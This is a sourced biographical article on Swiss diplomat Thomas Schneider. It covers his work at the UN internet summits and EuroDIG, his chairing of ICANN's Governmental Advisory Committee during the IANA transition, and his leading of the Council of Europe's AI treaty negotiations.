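# Thomas Schneider: Swiss communications diplomat and chair of the Council of Europe AI treaty negotiations

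## Early career: the UN internet summits and the forums that followed, from 2003

Thomas Schneider (born 1972) is a Swiss ambassador and a vice-director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German), which belongs to the federal department for environment, transport, energy and communications. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the US-based non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. From April 2022 he chaired the Council of Europe committee that wrote the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. In both roles he presided over governments as they argued about who should set the rules for a technology that private companies mostly build and run. Both jobs grew out of work that began in 2003, when he joined OFCOM and Switzerland was preparing to host a UN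 summit on the information society.

### Posts at OFCOM

Schneider has a master's degree in history, economics and English. After joining OFCOM, he coordinated Switzerland's positions on the UN summit and on internet governance, according to the office's press release *Thomas Schneider appointed Vice-Director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications* (2017). By October 2014 he was deputy head of international affairs, according to a biography from the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group (2014). On 1 April 2017 he succeeded the retiring Frédéric Riehl as head of the international relations service and vice-director of the office. He has the title of ambassador in official biographies from the same year.

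Schneider now heads international relations at OFCOM jointly with Jorge Cancio. OFCOM's *Organisation chart* (2025) lists them as co-heads, with Schneider still a vice-director, but gives no date or reason for the change. Other sources don't clarify the change because they give him different titles. RegHorizon's *Thomas Schneider*, a conference biography, has "co-director", while the speaker list in Digital Watch's *Welcome speeches*, from a 2026 meeting, still has "director".

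### The summit and the quarrel over the internet

The UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met twice, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its official purpose was to spread the benefits of the internet to poorer countries. Governments soon disagreed about human rights, the role of the media, funding, and who should run the internet.

The last of these disputes concerned a small but important part of the network, the central records of names and addresses, which ICANN kept under private contracts and US law. Marc Furrer, the Swiss state secretary for the summit, described the two camps in an essay for ICT4Peace's *World Summit on Information Society* (2005). Some delegations wanted the summit to take up everything to do with the internet. Others, supported by many companies, wanted no change and no interference from governments.

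In mid-November 2003 the summit's preparatory committee asked the host country to broker a text. Furrer split the package into single issues and gave each one a negotiating group with its own leader. The group on internet governance reached agreement late on 6 December. The agreement left ICANN's future undecided and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group that would include companies and civil society and report to the Tunis summit. Funding was harder to agree on, because African governments wanted a compulsory new fund and the European Union and Japan opposed one. Furrer carried proposals between the African and European delegations, which never sat down together. They settled 24 hours before the opening.

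The only source that calls Schneider Furrer's "right hand" is an official biography, *Thomas Schneider*, on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, which later came out of the summit. A 2018 CV, the Council of Europe's *Thomas Schneider*, credits him with coordinating all Swiss activities in both phases on Furrer's behalf, including the hosting, and with representing Switzerland in the summit's bureau for the Tunis phase. OFCOM's press release supports the coordinating role in more modest terms. When the people who ran the Geneva talks named their negotiating team in 2005, they listed Furrer, Riehl, the diplomat Markus Kummer and the ambassador Daniel Stauffacher, but not Schneider. These accounts are compatible, since a delegation needs someone to coordinate its work while others negotiate, and Schneider was in his first year at the office.

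The argument over control resumed at the last preparatory meeting before the Tunis summit, in September 2005. The United States refused to give up its position, the European Union wanted governments and companies to share responsibility, and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, offered to take over the job. Swissinfo's *Pre-summit talks fall on deaf ears* quoted the American coordinator, David Gross: "It's not a negotiating issue, this is a matter of national policy." Furrer complained that there had been no real political negotiation with the Americans on the main points.

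Governments agreed to continue the discussion in a forum open to everyone with a stake in the matter, as the UN working group had proposed. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006. The summit also adopted a definition of internet governance under which governments, the private sector and civil society shape the internet's rules "in their respective roles". According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, the working group had left open what role governments should play, and governments were still disputing it twenty years later.

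### What a multistakeholder meeting can do

In this "multistakeholder" approach, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups take part in making or discussing policy alongside governments. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017* (2017), the transcript of a closing session in Geneva in December 2017, illustrates this approach. Schneider was on stage with Lynn St. Amour, who chaired the forum's advisory group, and participants could speak from microphones in the aisles or join an online queue. Speakers included a public affairs official from an Indian operators' association and Vint Cerf of Google. One private sector participant complained that about 60 per cent of the workshops came from civil society and that some panels had no speaker from business or government. St. Amour replied that civil society had also submitted the most proposals, out of some 300, and that business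 could send in more. An organiser from a civil society coalition then explained that their business panellist had cancelled at the last moment.

Nobody voted in that session, as the IGF takes no binding decisions. An early speaker wanted to "reinforce the fact" that it makes no binding recommendations either. It can, however, bring a subject to people who do decide and let them hear objections early. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #22 Eurodig Inviting Global Stakeholders* (2025) records Schneider calling the IGF "a decision-shaping platform" that does not make decisions. He added that intergovernmental bodies and businesses had often picked up issues first raised there. That is plausible but hard to test, because an idea raised at a large conference is usually circulating elsewhere too.

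Since 2006 Schneider has represented Switzerland in the advisory group, which selects the workshops, and has coordinated the Western European and allied governments within it. His official biographies are the source for this role, though several written years apart agree on it.

### EuroDIG

Bernard Maissen, OFCOM's director general, describes the founding of the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG) in the foreword to Carvell's *Internet Governance* (2022). By his account, a handful of people from different organisations agreed over a glass of wine during an ICANN meeting in Paris in June 2008 that Europe needed its own version of the IGF, and that no single institution should control it. They felt they had no right to the name "European IGF", so they chose a humbler one. Schneider and Sandra Hoferichter, EuroDIG's secretary general, wrote the afterword, so the book is largely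 an insiders' history. However, EuroDIG's *Messages from Strasbourg*, published in 2008, supports the main point and lists Schneider among ten named organisers.

The first EuroDIG meeting took place at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg in October 2008 and drew over 170 registrations. Schneider led the programme committee with Lee Hibbard, a Council of Europe official. OFCOM and the European Broadcasting Union hosted the second meeting in Geneva. GISWatch's *European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG)* describes OFCOM as one of the project's biggest institutional supporters in its early days. By 2010 registrations had passed 400 and the European Parliament had endorsed EuroDIG as the regional IGF for Europe.

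EuroDIG had no legal existence for its first four years and could not open a bank account. In June 2012, in Stockholm, 24 founding members created a support association under Swiss law and elected Schneider and Hibbard as co-presidents. Biographies usually shorten Schneider's role to "president since 2012". He now holds the presidency alone, and the board list from EuroDIG (2025) shows him on the board continuously since 2012, with a term running to 2027.

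The most lasting invention of EuroDIG's founders was the "Messages", a few bullet points from each session recording what most people found important, where they agreed and where they disagreed. The Messages were a way around an old disagreement over whether the IGF should produce a formal outcome document. Many Western participants opposed one because they feared that people who have to negotiate a text stop talking freely, while others saw no point in a conference that ended without one. From 2010 a named rapporteur wrote the Messages, and nobody negotiated them afterwards. This works only as long as participants trust the rapporteur, and by the founders' account they did.

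In 2015 EuroDIG tried to write a shared paper on net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. Its participants failed to agree, as had those at an earlier global meeting in São Paulo. Schneider and Hoferichter write frankly in Carvell about this failure and about the complaint that such forums are "talk-shops". They note that some of the business and government representatives who insist that the meetings stick to dialogue also report that their superiors won't approve the trip because the meetings decide nothing.

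### The Geneva forum of 2017

The 2017 global IGF had no host until Switzerland offered Geneva. According to his official biographies, Schneider was responsible for organising the meeting for the Swiss government and co-chaired that year's advisory group. The transcript of the closing session confirms at least that he co-chaired that session. The meeting ran from 18 to 21 December at the UN's Geneva office, with more than 2,000 delegates and over 200 sessions, according to the chair's summary from the Internet Governance Forum (2017). The theme covering newer subjects, including artificial intelligence, big data and connected devices, had the most sessions.

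The meeting's main written product was the "Geneva Messages", grouped by main session. At the close, Krystyna Marty Lang, a Swiss foreign ministry official, presented them as new to the global forum but already tested at national and regional ones. The format came from EuroDIG, and this is probably the clearest case of something Schneider helped to devise passing into a UN process. The messages were modest in content. One recorded broad support for better coordinated digital governance but left the design of such a system for further discussion.

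The Geneva Internet Platform's *IGF 2017 Report* (2017) was more favourable, finding "many convergences", perhaps more than in world politics that year. The platform is a Swiss government initiative, and Schneider has sat on its steering committee since 2014, so the report is not an outside assessment.

### The UN panel and the twenty-year review

In 2018, the UN Secretary-General made the next attempt to give these discussions more weight by setting up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Its members included Doris Leuthard, who had been president of the Swiss Confederation when Geneva hosted the forum. Schneider attended the panel's meetings as her personal adviser and contributed to its report, *The Age of Interdependence* (2019). Official biographies are again the only source for this role. The report proposed a stronger IGF with more political influence. Writing in 2022, Maissen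 asked why it had then been so difficult to agree even on a small body to carry the forum's views to decision-makers. He attributed the difficulty to distrust, because many of those involved would block any new structure they did not expect to control.

Schneider's documented part in the twenty-year review of WSIS came through EuroDIG. In June 2025, at the IGF in Norway, he presented the views that Mark Carvell, a former British official, had helped gather from Europeans. They wanted the UN to make the IGF permanent instead of continuing to renew its mandate ten years at a time, and they asked that the review not happen "behind closed doors in New York among some diplomats".

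On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly granted the first request when it adopted the outcome by consensus, as resolution A/RES/80/173, and made the IGF permanent. EuroDIG probably deserves little credit for this, since by CircleID's account nobody in the final negotiations challenged the idea. The second request was less successful. Earlier drafts had gone through public consultations and drawn more than 100 written comments, but when governments began the final round on 9 December they excluded everyone else, even the advisory group meant to link the two sides.

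The negotiations nearly failed in those last days. Governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs in the third revision, and the United States said it could not support the document, though it did not force a vote. Russia and some developing countries, among others, wanted a separate track for governments inside the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the existing model thought this would destroy it. Global Partners Digital (2025) describes the compromise as a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part. Governments left long-term funding unresolved and asked the Secretary-General for a proposal. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* gives 2035 as the date of the next full review.

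### Committees in Strasbourg

Alongside these forums, Schneider was working in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, and Switzerland is a full member although it is outside the EU. The Council's committees draft texts for governments to adopt, including treaties that bind the states that ratify them. A committee chair therefore has to get governments to agree on wording, which EuroDIG had avoided.

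Schneider's posts at the Council of Europe go back almost as far as his IGF work. According to his CV on the organisation's website, he chaired an expert group on human rights in the information society from 2006 to 2009 and another on new media from 2009 to 2011, then served as vice-chair of a group on the rights of internet users. In 2011 he joined the bureau of the steering committee on media and information society, the small group that runs the committee's business. The committee elected him chair in December 2017, the month of the Geneva forum.

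He held that chair in 2018 and 2019 and was vice-chair in 2020 and 2021, according to a second biography, also titled *Thomas Schneider*, from the Internet Governance Forum. The same biography lists him as a bureau member, from 2019 to 2021, of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which did the preparatory work for the AI treaty. When the negotiating committee needed a chair in 2022, Schneider had served on Council of Europe committees for about sixteen years.

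## Chairing governments at ICANN, 2014 to 2017

Schneider was one of three vice-chairs of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) when its members elected him chair in October 2014. ICANN had worked under an arrangement with the US government since its founding in 1998. Companies, engineers, users' groups and the managers of national domains such as .ch develop ICANN's policies, and a board of directors makes the final decisions. Governments have no vote on the board, but the GAC's chair attends board meetings as a liaison. The GAC had 162 members by March 2016.

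### The force of GAC advice

Under the bylaws that applied when Schneider took office, ICANN's board could reject advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), but it had to give its reasons and then try "in good faith" to find a solution acceptable to both sides. If they found none, the board could go ahead. ICANN had no such duty to negotiate with any other group, according to *Annex 11* (2016) by CCWG-Accountability, the working group that later rewrote the rule. In a dispute over safeguards for new domain endings in highly regulated sectors, the board admitted that it had not formally followed the agreed process, according to the committee's *GAC Communiqué* (2016).

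The GAC adopted its advice by consensus, which its rules defined as general agreement "in the absence of any formal objection". A single government could therefore block advice. However, a simple majority of members could change the rule, and this possibility led to the hardest dispute of Schneider's time as chair.

### A contested election

The members voted by secret ballot in Los Angeles on 14 October 2014, with one vote per country. Schneider received 61 votes and Imad Hoballah of Lebanon 37. Murphy (2014), in *GAC elects Swiss rep as new chair*, called the procedure unprecedented, and Schneider said the post had never before had more than one candidate.

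The transcript in ICANN's *GAC Meeting* (2014) shows how sore the committee was. After the result, Hoballah told his colleagues that the rest of ICANN saw the GAC as "a very, very big problem", slow and polarised. He thought the campaign had made things worse by dividing governments into camps, though he did not blame Schneider. Schneider replied that Switzerland had accepted the nomination only because other delegations asked. He said that a multistakeholder approach should not resemble a western in which the people with the best guns win. He offered Swiss politics as a better model, since German speakers could always outvote the other language groups but sometimes give way so that the minorities accept the rules. The comparison is imperfect because Switzerland can ultimately hold a vote, whereas the GAC's rules did not allow one on its advice.

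In OXIL's *Exclusive interview*, given as he took office, Schneider promised to be the chair of all members, "whether they voted for me or for the other candidate". He disagreed with ICANN's own chair, who had recently said he saw no connection between ICANN and human rights. Schneider argued that ICANN's decisions clearly affect freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and privacy. He said that ICANN, as a private American corporation, did not have a government's direct obligations but still had to ensure its procedures and decisions respected human rights. He applied the same standard to governments and wanted outside checks on the GAC's advice. Asked whether ICANN could do without American oversight, he said the whole ICANN community should decide. He thought the answer would depend largely on whether people considered the safeguards against "capture by special interests" strong enough.

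Sources differ on when his first term began, probably because the change of chair did not go to plan. Schneider had arranged to take over after the GAC's next meeting, in February 2015, and told members that his office could not release him from all his other duties by the end of that week. But the outgoing chair, Heather Dryden of Canada, had decided to leave at once. ICANN's *Minutes* (2014) list Schneider as the GAC's liaison at a board meeting on 16 October, and Dryden (2014) named him in a message as her replacement, from 17 October, on the group coordinating the US handover. He therefore became chair in practice in mid-October 2014, two or three days after the vote.

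### The terms of the American withdrawal

In March 2014 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, announced that it wanted to give up its oversight of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the internet's central records. It asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a proposal, which had to have broad support, keep the system stable and not hand the American role to a government-led or intergovernmental body.

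Many people in ICANN welcomed the plan but worried that the corporation would answer to nobody once the United States had left. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who all took part in the process, wrote in 2022 that groups of companies and internet users jointly demanded reform at ICANN's London meeting in June 2014. This led to a cross-community working group on accountability (CCWG), whose most important reforms had to be in place before the handover. By March 2016 its participants had exchanged more than 12,000 emails and held more than 205 meetings or calls, according to ICANN's *CCWG-Accountability Engagement Session* (2016).

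The working group's main invention was the "Empowered Community", a body through which five groups within ICANN, including the GAC, could together reject budgets, block changes to the bylaws or remove the board. The GAC could choose whether to take part as a decision-maker. It was also one of the organisations that had to respond to all twelve recommendations as a package, so Schneider had to secure a response that no GAC member would block.

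### Stress test 18 and Recommendation 11

The working group wrote 38 "stress tests" to check its proposals against events that might strain the new system. In number 18, the GAC replaced consensus with majority voting. A majority of governments could then adopt advice over the objections of the rest. Because the board's duty to negotiate applied to all GAC advice, unanimous or not, a board that disagreed would have to seek a solution with a divided committee, in effect arbitrating among sovereign states. Some GAC members had already said they wanted to change the consensus rule. The NTIA regarded the scenario as a direct test of whether governments would gain significantly more influence.

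Under Recommendation 11, the board would have to negotiate only over advice that the GAC had adopted without any formal objection. It would still have to consider other advice and explain any decision not to follow it. In exchange, the board would need a 60 per cent vote to reject consensus advice, instead of a simple majority. The board had sixteen voting members in 2014, so with everyone voting this meant ten votes instead of nine.

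That one vote took months to settle. Brazil proposed a two-thirds threshold, or eleven votes, and wanted each advisory committee to define consensus for itself. Denmark and other European governments proposed requiring two-thirds of the board to reject unanimous advice, but a simple majority to reject advice that only a very small minority opposed. Neither proposal won enough support. The working group's third draft combined the strict definition of consensus with the two-thirds threshold, and the body that makes policy for generic domains such as .com objected that this gave governments too much power. According to NCUC's *Recommendation 11*, an account from ICANN's non-commercial users, the deadlock ended in February 2016, when members combined the 60 per cent threshold with a new restriction on governments.

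Under this restriction, called the "carve-out", the GAC could speak but not vote when the Empowered Community considered challenging the board for carrying out the GAC's consensus advice. A challenge that normally needed the support of four groups would then need only three, as long as no more than one objected. The working group wanted to stop governments from obtaining a decision through their privileged channel to the board and then helping to protect it from challenge. The board worried that three groups could now dismiss all its members. The final version allowed three groups to do so only after an independent review had found that the board broke the bylaws by following GAC advice.

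### Objections from two directions

Argentina, Brazil, France, Paraguay and Peru led the opposition to Recommendation 11, according to Teleanu (2016), in *ICANN55*. They argued that it threatened the GAC's autonomy. The committee had chosen to work by consensus, but if only consensus advice obliged the board to negotiate, outsiders would in effect be setting the committee's working methods. Several governments also called the carve-out discriminatory, because no other group lost its vote when the community challenged decisions based on that group's proposals. At a meeting of senior officials on 7 March 2016, Brazil, France, Peru and Russia said the package would marginalise governments.

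Canada, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the European Commission answered that Recommendation 11 instructed the board and left the GAC free to give whatever advice it liked. They read the text correctly. But advice is worth less if the board can set it aside without negotiating, and the opponents were right that the rule would discourage the GAC from abandoning consensus, as it was intended to do.

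Among the supporters, Australia and the United Kingdom did not want the GAC to have any decision-making role in the Empowered Community. Mark Carvell, then the British delegate, said that several governments would support "solely an advisory role" (Domain Mondo, 2016). Switzerland was among the governments that wanted to endorse the package as it stood, which might have made Schneider's position awkward. But his colleague Jorge Cancio represented Switzerland in the working group's calls, so Schneider did not have to argue the Swiss case there himself.

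In January 2016 Schneider told the working group that the GAC had no position on Recommendation 11. Sánchez Ambía (2016) forwarded the message to the members in *GAC views on draft recommendations of the third draft proposal*. Philip Corwin, a lawyer, was "astounded" that the GAC had not even explained its divisions. But Thomas Rickert, one of the group's chairs, called it "great news" that governments had not rejected any of the recommendations, and the process eventually moved forward on that basis.

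### The Marrakech text

ICANN met in Marrakech from 5 to 10 March 2016. The GAC had planned five sessions on the package and had to finish by Tuesday 8 March for the board to send everything to Washington that week. After the first weekend, Teleanu reported that the GAC could support the package, say that it was not opposed while noting some governments' concerns, or state that it had no common position.

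The text that members agreed late on Tuesday mostly followed the second option, but borrowed from the other two. In it, the GAC supported Recommendations 1 to 10 and 12, but recorded "no consensus" on Recommendation 11 and on the carve-out, which was part of Recommendations 1 and 2. The GAC said it was willing to join the Empowered Community as a decision-maker, "under conditions to be determined internally". It acknowledged that some delegations could not endorse the proposal as a whole, but stated that it had "no objection to the transmission of the proposal to the ICANN Board".

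The last sentence worked because governments such as Brazil and France only had to let the package move to the next stage, not call it acceptable. They could also point to a written record of their disagreement. Supporters got what the timetable required, but opponents won no change to the package. Murphy (2016) reported in *Governments still split on ICANN accountability plan, but will not block it* that a South American bloc, France and Portugal were still unhappy the next morning.

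The governments argued over all this in open meetings. Schneider told the board on 9 March that people who had never worked for a government were surprised to see how hard the work was, according to the transcript from ICANN (2016). Only the session in which ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee drafts its communiqué, the document that carries its formal advice, was still closed. The committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2016) record that Schneider proposed at the start of that session to open it too, "in the spirit of the open discussions" earlier in the week. Nobody objected, and the committee put open meetings on the list for its next review of the rules.

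### Did Schneider negotiate the compromise?

Schneider's official biographies say that he "negotiated the compromise" among governments that made the transition possible. The claim would be wrong if it referred to the deal over 60 per cent and the carve-out, which the working group struck. The working group's own history of the drafts credits Brazil, Denmark, a group of European governments and Keith Drazek of the domain company Verisign with the main proposals.

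The claim holds up better for the Marrakech text. The working group's chairs consulted Schneider early on about the GAC's decision rules, according to call notes published by ICANN. In the chat from a January 2016 call, also kept by ICANN, Cancio wrote that "our GAC Chair is working on the new GAC input", which is direct evidence that Schneider helped to prepare the committee's positions. He then presided over the sessions that produced the final wording, but the minutes do not record who wrote it. The morning after, ICANN's chair, Steve Crocker, congratulated "everyone" on the work, and Schneider spoke of what "we" had done. The records support saying that he led the negotiation among governments, but not that he devised the formula.

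### After the transition

The US government gave up its role later in 2016, and the accountability reforms went into ICANN's bylaws. By 2022 the community had not used any of the Empowered Community's powers, according to Drazek and colleagues, who take this as a sign of careful design. They were assessing their own work, though, and the powers had also not been tested in a real conflict. The carve-out, which applies only when the community challenges the board, had therefore never come into play.

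At Marrakech the GAC approved terms of reference for a working group on human rights and international law, a subject Schneider had raised in 2014. He also complained to the board that governments could not keep up with ICANN's workload and still consult their ministries properly. He wanted ICANN's groups to discuss the most pressing subjects together instead of having the same conversation five times in separate meetings.

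His re-election in 2016 was much calmer than the first vote. Schneider was the only nominee and won by acclamation, according to Yrjö's mailing-list message *Elections of GAC leadership*. Six people stood for five vice-chair posts, and Iran suggested giving the losing candidate, from Niue, a post as well "so that everybody would be happy".

Schneider did not complete his second term. CIO Africa's *Newly Elected Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) Chair Manal Ismail* reports that after his promotion at OFCOM in 2017, he announced he would step down because the new job left him less time for ICANN. Two candidates stood to replace him, and he told members in Abu Dhabi that having a choice was good for the GAC. Manal Ismail of Egypt beat Olga Cavalli of Argentina by 59 votes to 50, according to the GAC's *ICANN60* (2017). She took over at the end of the meeting, less than two months before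 the Geneva forum opened.

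## Chairing the negotiation of the Council of Europe AI treaty, 2022 to 2024

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) first met in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. It elected Schneider as chair for one year, renewable once. The vice-chair was Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, who had led the preparatory committee, CAHAI. The members agreed unanimously to recommend a legally binding text that interested states outside the organisation could also join, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). They asked Schneider to prepare the first draft before their next meeting in September. This gave him more influence over the text than he had at ICANN, where governments responded to proposals that others had written.

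The Committee of Ministers, through which the member governments make joint decisions, had set the mandate. It wanted general principles based on the Council's human rights standards but also "conducive to innovation", according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024). Bjørn Berge, the deputy secretary general, opened the Rome meeting. The Council of Europe's *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as regulating "as much as necessary, not as much as possible". Both sides in the later disputes could therefore claim to be defending the mandate.

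### Who was at the table

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the drafting. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the others were Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. With the 46 member states, this makes 57 states, plus the European Union, for which the European Commission negotiated. Schneider speaks of 55 countries. The most likely reason for the difference is timing, since some observer states joined after the committee had published its terms of reference, according to its web page, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

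The eleven non-member states had no vote, but they could speak and propose wording. They also had some leverage because the committee wanted a treaty they would sign. Another 68 observers came from civil society and industry.

### From the first draft to Vilnius

Delegations had Schneider's "Zero Draft" by August 2022. It included a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system and a right to have a human review certain decisions. It also suggested definitions of practices that states might prohibit, such as some kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. The final treaty has no such list and leaves each party to assess whether it needs a ban or a moratorium. The draft's principles also covered environmental protection, which the final treaty mentions only in its preamble.

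At the September meeting Schneider went through the draft chapter by chapter, but the EU could not negotiate because it had not yet agreed a mandate for Strasbourg. It was still working on its own AI Act. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that, until the EU had a mandate, neither the Commission nor any EU government could take an official position on the draft. They could only ask questions. This kept 27 of the 46 member states out of the first debate on substance. Delegations from outside Europe had no such restriction, and some argued that the treaty should not reflect only a European point of view. Some delegations also wanted it to deal mainly with public authorities. The EU's governments gave the Commission its mandate in November.

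The schedule slipped several times. In January 2023 the official deadline was still September of that year, and Schneider proposed finishing by 15 November. But the committee completed its second reading in December, and the Council of Europe (2023) published the resulting draft on 18 December. The third reading took two more meetings. Delegates settled the text at the second, from 11 to 14 March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

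Foreign ministers adopted the treaty in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, and Schneider calls it the Vilnius Convention. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day. Two weeks later the committee elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as its new chair, with Schneider as vice-chair.

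### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the committee created a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty, which would report to the full committee. The United States and the other observer states could take part, but NGOs, academics and companies could not. In January 2023 civil society groups protested that they had lost their place in the drafting. Their observers had attended every CAHAI meeting for two years.

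Euractiv, a news site that covers EU politics, reported that the United States had asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Its anonymous sources said that the committee had never formally decided the matter, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, wrote the proposal into the minutes as if the committee had approved it. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes these passages.

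The official documents contradict part of this account. The Council of Europe list of decisions from September 2022 includes the drafting group, but the secretariat prepares such documents, so the list cannot show whether the secretariat reported the meeting faithfully. In January, the full committee approved an amended report of the September meeting, discussed the complaint and upheld the decision, which is better evidence. Neither meeting report names the United States as the source of the idea. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes also blamed "non-Member States" in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). An American request is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources and opponents of the decision.

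Rotenberg's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was among the observers who wrote to Schneider before the January meeting, along with AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it work, and four member states supported closer observation. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records Schneider's reply that the committee had made its decision and only its voting members could change it. He added that involving outsiders in treaty negotiations was normal at the Council of Europe, but that this did not mean every discussion was open to everyone.

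He also proposed a way to keep the observers involved. The full committee would meet before and after every session of the drafting group. Within a few days of each session, all participants would receive the new wording with an explanation of the changes, and could then comment and propose their own text. The committee accepted this plan.

It did not satisfy the critics. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes argued that the Council had copied the wrong precedent by following its 2001 cybercrime convention, a treaty about police cooperation. Civil society had taken part when governments more recently updated the Council's data protection convention. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* reports that a group of observers wrote to Schneider again in July 2023 to say they deeply regretted the exclusion. Rotenberg later told a Swiss journalist that it had been "a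 bad start".

Schneider defended the closed group in the same article, Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, which appeared shortly before the final round of talks. He said that delegates need "an environment they feel comfortable in" to find a compromise and convince their governments that they gave everything in the negotiations. His argument is reasonable, since delegates find it harder to give up a position they have defended in public. But some participants told Swissinfo that by the time NGOs saw a compromise, governments had already agreed on it and the NGOs could no longer change it.

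Schneider had acted differently at ICANN in 2016, when he proposed opening the one session that governments still held in private. The governments' committee there wrote advice that ICANN's board could reject, while the delegates in Strasbourg were writing obligations for their own states.

### Private companies: opt-out or opt-in

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should bind states to regulate private companies as well as their own authorities. The United States proposed leaving out binding rules for companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed, arguing that human rights conventions traditionally protect people against the state and not against other private parties. Rotenberg called companies the greatest threat where AI is concerned, and said that a treaty that didn't cover them would let businesses spread deepfakes and disinformation without consequences.

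By early 2024 the drafting group had two models:

- **Opt-out.** The treaty would apply to the public and private sectors alike, but a state could temporarily exempt private companies, and the parties would review the situation after a few years. The EU wanted this model, and civil society groups preferred it to the alternative.
- **Opt-in.** The treaty would bind states only in respect of the public sector. For companies, governments would merely "seek to ensure" that suitable measures were in place. The United States favoured this model, and so did Switzerland.

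A country could end up with the same rules for its companies under either model, but the default differed. Under opt-out, a government that wanted to exempt its companies would have to say so openly. An insider told Swissinfo that the Americans wanted to avoid this embarrassment and therefore preferred a lower standard for everyone.

Both camps wrote open letters. On 24 January 2024, during the committee's ninth meeting, American industry groups wrote to Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, to "strongly recommend against the inclusion of binding standards for private industry". They said such standards would endanger American leadership in AI, and complained that EU technology laws already discriminated against American companies. More than 90 NGOs and academics called on the negotiators to cover both the public and private sectors. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights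 carve outs* shows that the signatories also opposed a blanket exemption for national security. Their demands went further than the opt-out model, which would still have let states exempt companies for a time.

The January meeting ended in stalemate. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies. The committee had one more meeting to finish its work.

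### What Article 3 requires

The compromise is in Article 3 of the treaty's certified text (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf, so a government cannot escape its obligations by hiring a contractor. The article covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

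For all other private actors, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare how it will do this. It can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies directly, or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

This text combines elements of both models. Every party must address risks from private actors, which is more than the opt-in model would have required, and a state that does not apply the principles to its companies must put that choice on record. But a state may keep the weaker option indefinitely. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, the duty does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough. The drafters only "expect" such states to develop their approach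 over time. Each party must also report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that.

The few declarations made so far include both routes. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, so at least one European government has opted for the flexibility that the United States had sought.

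A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the exemption covers private companies that do security work as well as state agencies. The treaty still applies to ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. National defence is entirely outside the treaty because the Council of Europe's statute excludes the subject. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with rights.

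The NGOs therefore lost on national security and got only part of what they wanted on companies. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, welcomed the text but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, from Rotenberg's centre, CAIDP.

### The charge that the chair favoured the United States

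Shortly before the final round, Euractiv published a more personal accusation. As Swissinfo quotes it, unnamed "sources familiar with the discussions" said the chair and the secretariat had not been neutral, and had promoted the arguments of the United States and other observer countries while setting aside those that contradicted them. Euractiv suggested as a motive that a diplomatic success would help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister who was then a candidate for secretary general of the Council of Europe. Berset declined to comment. Schneider said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset probably would not recognise him.

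Schneider called the charge of bias unfair. He said that all sides accused him of paying too little attention to their position. He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express an opinion, and said that when in doubt he would include a proposed amendment even if he was sure it would never win a majority. He also said that the Council had commissioned him to take a global approach: "We must take into account other cultures and legal systems."

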